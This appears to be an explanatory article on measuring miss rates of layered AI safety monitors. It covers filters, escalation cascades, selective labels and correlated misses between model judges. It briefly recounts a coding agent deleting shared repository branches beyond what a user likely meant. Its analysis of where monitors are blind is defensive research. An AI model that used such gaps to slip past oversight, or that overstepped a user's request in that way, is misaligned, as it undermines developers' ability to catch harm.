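# Evaluating AI safety monitors when earlier filters block the evidence

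## What is layered oversight, and what does each layer record?

Layered oversight means guarding an AI system with several checks, called layers. A layer may be an automatic classifier that sorts text into harmless and suspicious, a language model acting as a judge, or a human reviewer. The layers are meant to catch harmful cases, which are requests, responses or actions that the developer wants to stop or at least know about. Examples include a request for help making a nerve agent and a coding assistant's attempt to delete a database that nobody asked it to touch.

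Large AI developers now routinely build their safeguards in layers. OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and offline detection. Refusals are in effect a layer too, because when the model declines a request, later layers have no harmful response to catch.

Layers usually run in sequence, and an early one often determines which cases a later one receives. If the first layer stops a request, the second never produces a verdict on it. The records therefore lack many of the cases a developer would need to measure how well the second layer works.

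### Where the layers sit

The earliest check is on the prompt, before the model has written anything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes such a layer for Google's Gemini models, which looks for requests for help with cyberattacks. Other layers examine what the model produces. This is fairly simple for generated images. OpenAI checks the finished image and blocks it if it breaks the rules, before the user sees it.

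Text is harder to check because it reaches the user a few words at a time, so there is no finished product to inspect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one solution, in which classifiers track the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and pause the output when a harmful passage seems to be coming. A separate check then either blocks the passage or lets the text resume.

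Agents, which are models that run commands and edit files, need a check on actions as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may only have meant the copies on their own machine. In auto mode, a classifier evaluates such a command before it runs, using only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive one cannot sway the verdict. Two layers may therefore judge the same case from different information.

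Off-the-shelf toolkits cover several of these positions at once. *guardscope* (2026), a study of which agent actions such controls check, lists NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall. NeMo Guardrails has separate checks for inputs, outputs and execution, while LlamaFirewall combines several detectors, including a scanner for insecure code.

Review can also happen while an agent works or afterward. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a monitoring system alongside the agent that can pause or end a conversation. OpenAI warns that harmful actions can occur before the system intervenes. Accounts that cross a risk threshold may then go to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. Very few cases reach human review. IT Brief Australia reported that a similar system for OpenAI's internal coding agents covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps) in five months. About 1,000 conversations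 triggered moderate-severity alerts that went to human teams, and many of those came from OpenAI's deliberate tests.

Some gaps in these records are unrelated to one layer blocking cases from reaching another. OpenAI promises some customers that it will not retain their data, so there is not always a detailed explanation of why the system stopped a conversation. Some API requests carry no lasting conversation identifier, so the system cannot join them into a complete trajectory.

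### Why developers use more than one

Cost is the main reason. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every interaction with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the first. A probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input, adds much less computation because the model has to compute those activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model. A probe that draws on the whole network needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while a separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as many.

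Speed also matters because someone is usually waiting. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode has two stages. The first gives a one-word answer, and the second reasons through the case at length only if that answer is "block".

Another hope for layered oversight is that different layers will be good at different things. Cunningham and colleagues found that averaging the scores of a probe and a small text classifier caught more of the harmful exchanges in a test set than either caught alone. This result is encouraging, but it does not settle the hard question of how far one layer's strengths cover another's weaknesses.

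Human reviewers, the layer people tend to trust most, caught far fewer dangerous commands than an automatic classifier did in one experiment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands one by one. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose, so the result probably understates what a careful engineer would catch, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. But the decline over a session is a good argument for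 putting automatic layers before human review, so that each reviewer has fewer cases to read.

### Misses, false alarms and labels

A layer can miss a harmful case by letting it through, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that the layer lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Much of the literature calls these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Making a layer stricter usually lowers its miss rate but raises its false-alarm rate.

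Computing either rate requires labels as well as the layer's verdicts. A label is a finding about whether a case was actually harmful. It may come from a human expert or from a stronger model with more time and context, and it may be wrong. Deployment automatically produces enormous numbers of verdicts, but labeling takes effort, so most cases never get a label.

A miss rate also depends heavily on which harmful cases go into the denominator. In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that its misuse monitors caught 94.8% of cases in a biology test set and 80.6% in a cybersecurity set, so the miss rates were 5.2% and 19.4%. OpenAI built the sets to be challenging, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had picked out, and synthetic examples. The figures are useful for comparing versions of the system, but the miss rate on ordinary traffic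 could be higher or lower because the mix of harmful cases there is different and unknown.

Anthropic faced a milder version of the same problem with auto mode. Its test set contained 52 real dangerous actions, each of which an employee had rejected or a later review had flagged. The full classifier missed 17% of them, but this rate doesn't account for dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

### Blocking and escalating

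Layers can be connected in two basic ways, and what a log leaves out depends on which one is used. In both, an early layer, the filter, determines which cases reach a later layer, the monitor.

In the blocking arrangement, the filter stops suspicious cases and the monitor checks only the rest. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, for instance, it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because a miss could do so much damage. For a query of this kind, the log can hold the prompt and the filter's verdict, but not Fable 5's answer, because Fable 5 never wrote one. A reviewer could still label the prompt, but a monitor that checks responses has nothing to judge, so there is no record of what it would have decided about the answer.

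Blocking an agent's action also changes what the agent does next. When auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, so the log then records different actions from those the agent would have taken if the action had been allowed.

In the escalating arrangement, a filter that uses little compute sends suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more, and everything else goes through without that second check. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the general form. A probe gives every input x a score ρ(x). A rule π(x) equals 1 if the input should go to the second model, which the paper calls the expert, and 0 if not. Where π(x) = 1, the system computes the expert's score ε(x) and either uses it alone or averages it with the probe's. Where π(x) = 0, the system does not compute ε(x), so the final score is ρ(x).

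They wanted to train a rule that calls the expert only where the call would improve the result. For each training example, they needed the probability that the expert gave to the correct answer minus the probability that the probe gave to it. Calculating this difference requires a label and both scores, so they used labelled data on which they could run both models. The log of a running cascade would have contained the expert's score only for the inputs that the existing rule had sent to the expert.

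In an escalating arrangement, the first layer may not assess danger directly. In OpenAI's misuse monitoring, a fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model determines whether the content is dangerous and, if so, blocks it. A dangerous conversation that the fast classifier judged unrelated to either topic would never reach the reasoning model. Claude Code uses fixed rules as a filter, which let most actions, including reading files, searching text and editing files inside the project, go ahead without a call to the classifier.

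The arrangements also differ in how a harmful case gets through. It has to get past every layer under blocking, but one lenient verdict is enough under escalation, so misses add up. Anthropic published figures for each stage of auto mode, which uses escalation. The first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but increased misses. Out of every 100 dangerous actions in the small real-world test set, the first stage cleared 6.6 and the second cleared roughly 10 of the remaining 93.4, for a total of 17. The second stage therefore missed about 11% of the dangerous actions that reached it. The figures don't include its miss rate on the actions the first stage cleared, because it never ran on them.

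Some systems combine both arrangements. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, the probe passes prompts that score below one threshold and flags those that score above a higher one. A language model decides only the uncertain cases in between, which were about 8% of the total in one version. In their tests, such a cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at a small fraction of the cost, though the margins of uncertainty on the errors were wide. A log from it would lack the language model's verdict on the prompts with the lowest and highest probe scores.

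Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which the true outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision allowed to proceed. Bail is the standard example, because a court finds out whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases the defendant.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Constitutional Classifiers++ is an escalating system that Anthropic published in January 2026 with unusually detailed figures. It is meant to stop the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The name refers to a "constitution", a set of written rules about allowed and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate training examples for the classifiers.

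The filter is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results. It runs on every exchange while Claude is writing and keeps a moving average of its score so that a single odd word does not trigger it. When the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the monitor, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for this task. The monitor reads the response together with the prompt, because a passage can look harmless without the question it answers.

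Cunningham and colleagues give the final score as 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the monitor's. A log of final decisions would therefore not show how the monitor alone scored a case. To record that, the developer has to store the two scores separately.

Because the probe escalates exchanges instead of refusing them, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users, as Anthropic notes in its plain-language account. The probe also reduces computation. An earlier design used a small language model as its filter and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. Because that filter had to read everything, it accounted for about 77% of the system's computation. With the probe in its place, the whole system needs roughly a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange. According to Anthropic, the system adds about 1% to the computation needed to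 run the larger model Claude Opus 4.0.

The deployment figures come from shadow running, in which a layer processes live traffic and records its verdicts but nobody acts on them. Anthropic ran the system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, or about one in 110 of those escalated. The second classifier never judged the remaining 94.5% or so of exchanges.

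Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while the paper by Cunningham and colleagues defines it as the share of all queries that the system refuses. Only the paper's definition can be measured from logs alone, because separating harmless queries from harmful ones requires labels. The difference hardly affects the estimate of false alarms. Even if all 500 flagged exchanges in a million were harmless, the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.05%, so the figure is effectively an upper limit on that rate.

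It provides no such upper limit on misses. When a harmful exchange gets a low probe score, it passes through and the record shows only that score, as it would for a harmless exchange. The escalation rate and the flag rate would be the same whether the 945,000 exchanges that the monitor never judged contained no harmful cases or a thousand.

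## Which miss rates can deployment logs show?

When a filter blocks the obvious harmful requests first, the monitor's log shows only how it performs on the requests that get through. A monitor that missed half the harmful requests in its log might miss a much smaller share if it were tested on all harmful requests, including the obvious ones.

### Three miss rates

Take a system with one filter and one monitor in the blocking arrangement, and pick a request at random. Let H = 1 if the request is harmful and F = 1 if the filter blocks it. Let M = 1 if the monitor flags it, or would flag it if the request got that far. Writing P(A | B) for the probability of A given B, there are three rates to keep apart:

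- The full-traffic miss rate is P(M = 0 | H = 1), the share of all harmful cases that the monitor would miss if every one of them reached it.
- The after-filter miss rate is P(M = 0 | H = 1, F = 0), the share that the monitor misses among the harmful cases the filter let through.
- The joint miss rate is P(F = 0, M = 0 | H = 1), the share of all harmful cases that both layers miss.

M is defined even for requests on which the monitor never ran, much as a jailed defendant in the bail example either would or would not have skipped trial if released.

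The joint rate equals the filter's miss rate, P(F = 0 | H = 1), times the monitor's after-filter miss rate. Using the monitor's full-traffic miss rate instead gives the right answer only if the monitor misses the same share of the harmful cases the filter blocks as of those it passes.

A miss rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran a rule-based layer and four language-model judges on the same 1,119 labelled agent actions. Each layer could answer "review", which hands the action to a person. One judge answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions whose correct label was "block". Changing whether "review" counted as a catch or a miss reversed five of Yang's conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that deferred most. The right choice depends on whether a human reviewer is actually available. In the example below, a layer either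 flags a request or misses it.

### An example with 1,000 harmful requests

Suppose an operator receives 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The filter blocks 800 of the harmful requests and passes the other 200. The monitor flags 100 of those 200 and misses the other 100. Its after-filter miss rate is therefore 100/200, or 50%, and the joint miss rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. The joint rate equals the filter's own miss rate of 20% multiplied by the monitor's after-filter miss rate of 50%.

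On these figures the monitor looks poor. But suppose we could look behind the filter and see what the monitor would have done with the 800 blocked requests, and that it would have caught 720 of them. The full table for the harmful requests would then be:

| | Monitor flags | Monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 720 (never observed) | 80 (never observed) | 800 |
| Filter passes | 100 | 100 | 200 |
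| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The full-traffic miss rate is 180/1,000, or 18%. The monitor misses 10% of the requests the filter blocks and 50% of those it passes, because in this example the requests that get past the filter are also hard for the monitor to catch.

The operator's log contains, at best, the second row and the total of the first. That total would be the same whether the monitor would have caught all 800 blocked requests or none, so the full-traffic miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

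Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured such a gap on real models, with the model's own refusals as the filter. Karne gave Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, 647 directly worded harmful requests eight times each, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 71 of them. Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful text, was set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. At that threshold, it flagged 77% of all the harmful requests but only 35% of those the model answered.

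Llama Guard 3 missed 23% of all the requests (its full-traffic miss rate) and 65% of the ones the model answered (its after-filter miss rate). About 46 of the 647 requests got past both the model's refusals and the classifier, a joint miss rate of roughly 7%. Three other text classifiers missed between 11% and 26% of all the requests and between 27% and 61% of the answered ones. The size of the gap is uncertain because the model answered only 71 requests, but every classifier missed a larger share of the answered requests than of all requests.

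### Which decisions need which rate

The joint miss rate measures how much harm is getting through now, because it describes the layers as they run together. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 harmful requests reach their goal, and that number doesn't depend on how well the monitor would have handled requests that the filter stopped.

The after-filter rate measures what the monitor contributes while the filter stays unchanged. Switching the monitor off would raise the share of harmful requests getting through from 10% to 20%. An operator with good labels can work this out from the log.

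Switching the filter off is another matter. The share getting through would then be the monitor's full-traffic miss rate, 18%, and nothing in the log reveals it. An operator who took the logged 50% as a guide would expect nearly three times as many misses as would really occur. The same problem arises when the filter crashes, when a developer loosens it to reduce false alarms, or when attackers find a reliable way around it. (In the last case the mix of harmful requests will probably change too, and even a correct 18% would be out of date.)

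Predicting the joint miss rate under a replacement filter takes even more information, because the operator needs to know which requests the monitor misses as well as how many. A new filter might also block 800 of the 1,000 harmful requests, but a different set of 800. The joint miss rate would fall to zero if the new filter blocked all 180 requests that the monitor misses, and rise to 18% if it passed them all.

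This is also why a layer's own miss rate is a bad guide to whether the layer is redundant. Yang could test this because every layer had judged every action. Adding a pack of rules about cloud services to the rule-based layer cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, with "review" counted as a miss. But when Yang put the layer behind any three of the four judges, the new version caught the same dangerous actions those judges had let through as the old one did. A blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of the dangerous actions by itself, yet it caught two or three of the dangerous actions that each trio let through.

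Karne goes further and argues that a catch adds nothing if the model would have refused the request anyway. This is true only while the model keeps refusing. Developers replace models often, and a new version may comply with requests that the current one refuses. The monitor's catches on those requests would then matter, which is a reason to measure both rates and not only the one that matches the current model.

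The after-filter miss rate can also rise when the system improves. Suppose the developer improves the filter so that it blocks 100 more of the harmful requests, 80 of which the monitor would have flagged. The filter now passes 100 harmful requests, of which the monitor flags 20 and misses 80. The monitor's after-filter miss rate has risen from 50% to 80%, though the monitor is unchanged and its full-traffic miss rate is still 18%. The joint miss rate has fallen from 10% to 8%. A team judged on the monitor's logged miss rate would be blamed for an improvement to the filter. Loosening the filter would lower the logged miss rate by letting through more harmful requests that the monitor easily catches.

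Under escalation, a monitor's logged miss rate can also be lower than its miss rate on full traffic. This happens when both layers have trouble recognising the same dangerous actions, because those actions never reach the monitor. The 11% miss rate of the second stage in Claude Code's auto mode may be too low for this reason.

### Missing labels and missing verdicts

An operator who wants to complete the table may lack the labels, the monitor's verdicts, or both. The remedies differ, so it helps to find out what is missing.

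Even the joint miss rate of 10%, which seems to come straight from the log, depends on labels that the log doesn't contain. The log records that the monitor let certain requests through, but not that 100 of them were harmful. Those 100 are among as many as 99,100 requests that neither layer flagged, and ordinarily nobody reads them. If the operator labelled only the requests that some layer had stopped, it would count 800 harmful requests blocked by the filter, 100 flagged by the monitor and no misses, so the measured miss rate would be zero however bad the layers were. To measure the misses, someone has to audit the unflagged traffic by labelling a random sample of it.

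Collecting more verdicts does not provide a false-negative rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a framework for guarding AI agents that records how often its checks allow and block, and where a policy running in shadow mode disagrees with the active one. The paper warns that none of these figures estimates a false-negative rate, which requires examples with known labels or an independent ruling on a sample. A disagreement identifies a case for the operator to review, but either policy may be wrong, and both may be wrong when they agree.

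Whether an operator can recover a missing verdict depends on what the monitor reads. If it reads prompts, the operator can run it later on stored copies of the blocked ones. In the example, the operator would run the monitor on the blocked requests, have people label them, and find 800 harmful ones, of which the monitor flags 720. Combined with labels for the passed requests, these results give the full-traffic miss rate of 18%. The operator must have kept the prompts and any earlier conversation the monitor would have used. The operator should also use the deployed version of the monitor, since each version has its own miss rate.

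When an earlier filter blocks a query, as with the biology queries that never reached Claude Fable 5, there is no response on which to rerun a monitor that reads responses. According to Google Cloud's documentation for its Gemini models, the candidate responses field is not set when a content filter blocks a prompt before it reaches the model. AWS explains that when a check on Amazon's Bedrock service intervenes on the input, the service returns a fixed message and discards the model's inference.

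The label is also uncertain here, because a harmful prompt does not guarantee a harmful response. The model might have refused or given a useless answer, so some of the 800 blocked requests might have produced nothing for the monitor to catch. The difficulty grows with every step for agents, because a block also changes what the agent does afterward.

For a system that blocks, the situation is as follows.

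| What happened to the case | Monitor's verdict | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Passed and flagged | In the log | Available if someone reviews the flag |
| Passed and not flagged | In the log | Missing until someone audits it |
| Blocked; monitor reads prompts | Missing, but a rerun supplies it | Available if someone reads the prompt |
| Blocked; monitor reads responses or actions | Missing, and no rerun can supply it | Available for the prompt only |

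Miss rates are easier to measure in systems that escalate only some cases to the monitor, because the cases that skip it still produce responses. An operator of a system like Constitutional Classifiers++ could store a random sample of the exchanges with low probe scores, then run the second classifier on those exchanges and have people label them.

### Retraining on the logs

Gaps in a log do more damage when a developer uses the log to train the next version of a layer. Suppose the developer in the example retrains the monitor on the requests that reached it. The new version learns from the 200 harmful requests that got past the filter and none of the 800 that the filter blocked. It might well get better at catching the 200 and worse at catching the blatant requests, which the old version caught 90% of the time. In that case, the after-filter miss rate would fall, and the log would not show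 the decline on blatant requests until the filter failed and let them through.

Most of the research on this problem comes from lending, where a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. In *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) studied a bank that repeatedly fits a model to its data, uses the model to approve applicants, and adds the repayment records of those approved to the data. They say that such a system censors a group of applicants if it rejects them in every round. The bank then never observes any outcomes for that group, so it cannot tell whether the rejections were justified.

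In the lending simulations, one group made up 15% of the population, and the starting data contained no one from that group who had repaid a loan. The first model therefore rejected the whole group. The simulations then ran 12 rounds of lending and retraining. In the main setup, the system approved 0% of the group's applications, compared with 58.6% for a system that had started with representative data. It approved at most 2.7% in any of the eight setups. Retraining did not correct the error because the applicants who would have exposed it never got a loan.

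The usual performance figures, computed from each system's own records, made the worse system look slightly better. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the main setup, the censoring system scored 0.795 on the applicants it had approved, and the system without censoring scored 0.779. On an unbiased sample of all applicants, the censoring system scored 0.671 and the other scored 0.777.

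A stricter approval rule can cause the same problem as a bad starting sample. In another of their simulations, the bank tightened its rule once, at the start, and every later model kept rejecting the group. The true AUC fell to 0.638, while the observed AUC was 0.790. A developer who tightens a filter for a launch and then retrains it only on the traffic it passes runs a similar risk.

The obvious remedy is to let some rejected cases through at random. When the simulated bank approved 1% of the applicants it would have turned down, it began to collect data on the group, and the true AUC in the main setup rose from 0.671 to 0.738. Small groups still yield few observations. If the group makes up 1% of rejected applicants and the bank approves 1% of rejections, one rejection in 10,000 will produce an observation from it. Chien and colleagues also tested telling rejected applicants what they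 could change to qualify. This often worked well for loans, but a safety filter that explained how to reword a blocked request would help attackers evade it.

Gathering more data of the same kind does not help much. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus et al., 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, a cut-off rule learned from data selected by an earlier one will fall short of the best such rule. A later thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), extends this to a sequence of rules, each trained on what the previous ones accepted. If the first rule is too strict and the training method never explores, the sequence can fail to reach the best rule. In one of the thesis's lending examples, a lender that started with a strict threshold made essentially useless decisions no matter how much data it collected.

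Performative prediction concerns models that change the population they make predictions about, as when applicants alter their behaviour to suit a bank's rules. An earlier result says that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's reactions are mild enough, but it assumes that the developer sees everyone's outcome. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows, with an example small enough to check by hand, that without this assumption retraining can go as wrong as possible, even if people do not react at all.

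In their example, each applicant has one feature x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. All applicants would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, which can range from 0 to B. It estimates an applicant's probability of repaying as σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the bank lends if θx is at least 0. Training minimises the log loss, a penalty that grows as the model assigns a lower probability to the actual outcome.

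If the bank knew every applicant's outcome, the average loss would be 0.9 log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 log(1 + e^(−θ)), with slope σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for any θ in the permitted range, the slope is positive and the best choice is θ = 0. But a bank that starts with any θ above 0 lends only to applicants with x = 1. On their records the loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)), which keeps falling as θ grows, so retraining sets θ to its maximum, B. The new model then gives 90% of applicants the lowest repayment probability it can, although all of them would repay, and the bank's records show no defaults and no errors.

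The example is contrived so that one parameter serves both groups, and the model applies whatever it learns about the first group in reverse to the second. A model with a separate parameter for each group would avoid this mistake, but it still could not learn anything about the 90% from the records. To address this, Valdrighi and colleagues train against the worst case for applicants without outcomes, using an assumed limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar applicants. This worked well in their lending simulation. But a bank with a fixed cut-off cannot learn that limit from the applicants it accepts, and for one experiment they estimated it from a small group that the bank had accepted at random.

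How far the lending findings apply to AI safeguards again depends on what the safeguard judges. A bank cannot find out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but a developer can have someone read a blocked prompt. For a filter that judges prompts, the developer can therefore avoid the problem by labeling some blocked prompts and including them in the training data. The findings apply fully to layers that judge responses or actions.

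Computer scientists have studied learning from such one-sided feedback since *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992). Apples arrive one at a time, and the learner either tastes each apple or throws it away. Tasting a rotten apple and throwing away a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) mentions spam filtering as a practical case, since people seldom check their spam folders. Sculley (2007) found that one-sided feedback can severely degrade the performance of standard learning methods.

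The theory shows how much missing feedback can raise the bound on a learner's mistakes. Suppose a learner that is told the truth about every apple tastes at most M₊ rotten apples and throws away at most M₋ good ones. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a learner that is told only about the apples it tastes and makes, on average, at most M₊ + 2√(T·M₋) mistakes over T apples. For example, if there are many kinds of apple and only one is good, a learner with full feedback can throw everything away until it is told that it has discarded a good apple, so it makes one mistake. For a learner that is told only about the apples it tastes, the bound for 10,000 apples is 200 mistakes on average.

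Much of that loss is unavoidable. Suppose the 10,000 apples come in 100 kinds, with 100 of each, and only one kind is good. A learner that tastes one of every kind bites into 99 rotten apples, while a learner that refuses to try some kind may throw away 100 good ones. If only one kind is bad, the problem almost disappears, because a learner that tastes everything soon bites into the bad kind and then avoids it. Raman and colleagues work out which problems resemble the first case and which resemble the second. The comparison suggests that a filter that blocks nearly everything in a subject is the hardest kind to correct from experience, and one that allows nearly everything is the easiest, though a safety team may have excellent reasons to prefer blocking.

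Most methods for this problem taste some unpromising apples at random. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) proved that when the labels contain no noise, a learner that follows a fixed rule can learn any problem that a randomized learner can. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner choose which apple to judge next. For the problem with one good kind, their results still imply that the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square root of the number of apples. But choosing the order helps a lot if good apples differ from rotten ones in some orderly way. For example, if every apple above a certain size is good and every smaller one is rotten, the learner can taste them from largest to smallest and stop after the first rotten one.

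## Do safety layers miss the same cases?

Developers often justify stacking layers by multiplying their miss rates. If one layer misses 20% of harmful cases and another misses 18%, the second should catch most of what gets past the first, and only 3.6% (0.20 × 0.18) should get past both. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give an example with invented rates in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A model refuses 60% of one type of attack, an input classifier stops 70%, and an output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the miss rates (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) gives 6% of attacks getting past all three layers, compared with 30% for the best single layer.

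Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the layers miss cases independently, meaning that the second layer is no more likely to miss a case the first layer missed than to miss any other. In the running example, the full-traffic miss rates are the 20% and 18% above, but 10% of the harmful requests got past both layers, nearly three times as many as the multiplication predicts.

Safety layers can fail together for ordinary reasons. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that an input that fools a model may also fool a judge from the same model family. They also point out that if an input classifier can't read Telugu written in Latin letters, the output classifier probably can't either.

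Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a vote among the results, in the hope that no two teams make the same mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 test by Knight and Leveson, in which the programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Coding agents seem to have the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, which also found substantial shared failure. In another study it cites, a vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures were independent.

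### Correlation between misses

Let p₁ and p₂ be the full-traffic miss rates of two layers. The share of harmful cases that both miss is exactly

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the prediction from multiplying the two layers' miss rates. The second corrects it for φ (phi), the correlation between the layers' misses. φ is 0 if the layers miss cases independently, 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

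In the running example, p₁ is 0.20 and p₂ is 0.18, so the square root is about 0.154. The joint miss rate of 0.10 exceeds the predicted 0.036 by 0.064, and φ is 0.064/0.154, or about 0.42. A second layer can still help when φ is positive. The monitor in the example halves the number of harmful requests that get through, although its 18% miss rate would lead an operator to expect a much larger reduction.

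φ cannot be calculated from a blocking system's log because it depends on p₂, the share of all harmful requests that the monitor would miss. In the example, p₂ could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, so φ could be anywhere from +0.67 to −0.67. It would be zero if p₂ were 50%, the share that the monitor misses among the harmful requests that reach it. Even an operator with perfect labels for the logged requests could not tell whether the two layers tend to miss the same requests or different ones. Finding out requires running both layers on the same labelled cases.

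### When every layer judges every case

Yang did this for agent actions with the rule layer, which matches 174 text patterns, and the four model judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that a layer should have blocked. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rule layer missed 13.4% of the actions, and 1.3% got past both it and one of those two judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

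To compare stacks whose layers have different miss rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates (for two layers, √(p₁p₂)). The result is the number of independent layers, each missing a share g, that would produce the observed joint miss rate. For the two judges, g is 0.105 and n is ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3. An operator who runs both gets the protection of 1.3 such layers for the price of two.

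A fully redundant pair has a count of 1 only if both layers have the same miss rate. If the worse layer misses everything the better one misses, the joint miss rate equals the better layer's miss rate, and n is ln(smaller miss rate)/ln(g). This value is slightly above 1 when the two rates are close and higher when they are far apart, and it is the floor against which any count should be compared. The running example has a count of about 1.39 layers and a floor of 1.03, which puts it among Yang's pairs of judges.

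| Stack | Equivalent layers if "review" is a catch | Equivalent layers if "review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
| Four judges | 1.79 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |

When "review" counted as a miss, the median correlation (φ) between two layers' misses was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.01 for a judge paired with the rule layer, which is a list of text patterns. One judge and the rule layer were therefore equivalent to more independent layers than four judges were.

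Using a second judge from another company did not help much. Yang ran a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave the equivalent of 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

Language models also share errors on other tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how two sentences relate, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli uses a different effective count, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ̄), where k is the number of judges and φ̄ is the average correlation between pairs. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, that gives about 2.2 votes. By a similar count, the ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) amounted to 3.5 votes.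 These counts can't be compared directly with Yang's, because they describe panels that pool their votes, while Yang's describe stacks in which one catch is enough. But both kinds of count suggest that adding more judges of the same kind helps little.

### What a layer adds to a stack

A new layer helps only with cases that the existing layers miss. Its miss rate, however, is an average over all harmful cases, and in a good stack the other layers already catch most of those. A layer's miss rate can therefore fall a great deal without the stack catching any more cases.

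This explains why the cloud-service rules improved Yang's rule layer but caught nothing that three judges together had let through. On the set of actions where the rules had almost all their effect, they caught 15 dangerous actions that the rule layer had previously missed, but all four judges had already caught every one. The new rules also made the rule layer's misses more correlated with the judges'. They removed misses that the judges did not share, so a larger proportion of the remaining misses were shared.

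Yang found that adding the rule layer to three judges caught more of the dangerous actions they had missed than adding a fourth judge did, even though the rule layer had a slightly higher miss rate. Counting "review" as a miss, the rule layer missed 13.9% of dangerous actions and the judges missed 13.3% on average. Yang tried both additions with each of the four possible trios of judges. Summed over the trios, the rule layer caught 86 of the dangerous actions that the three judges had let through, and the fourth judge caught 22.

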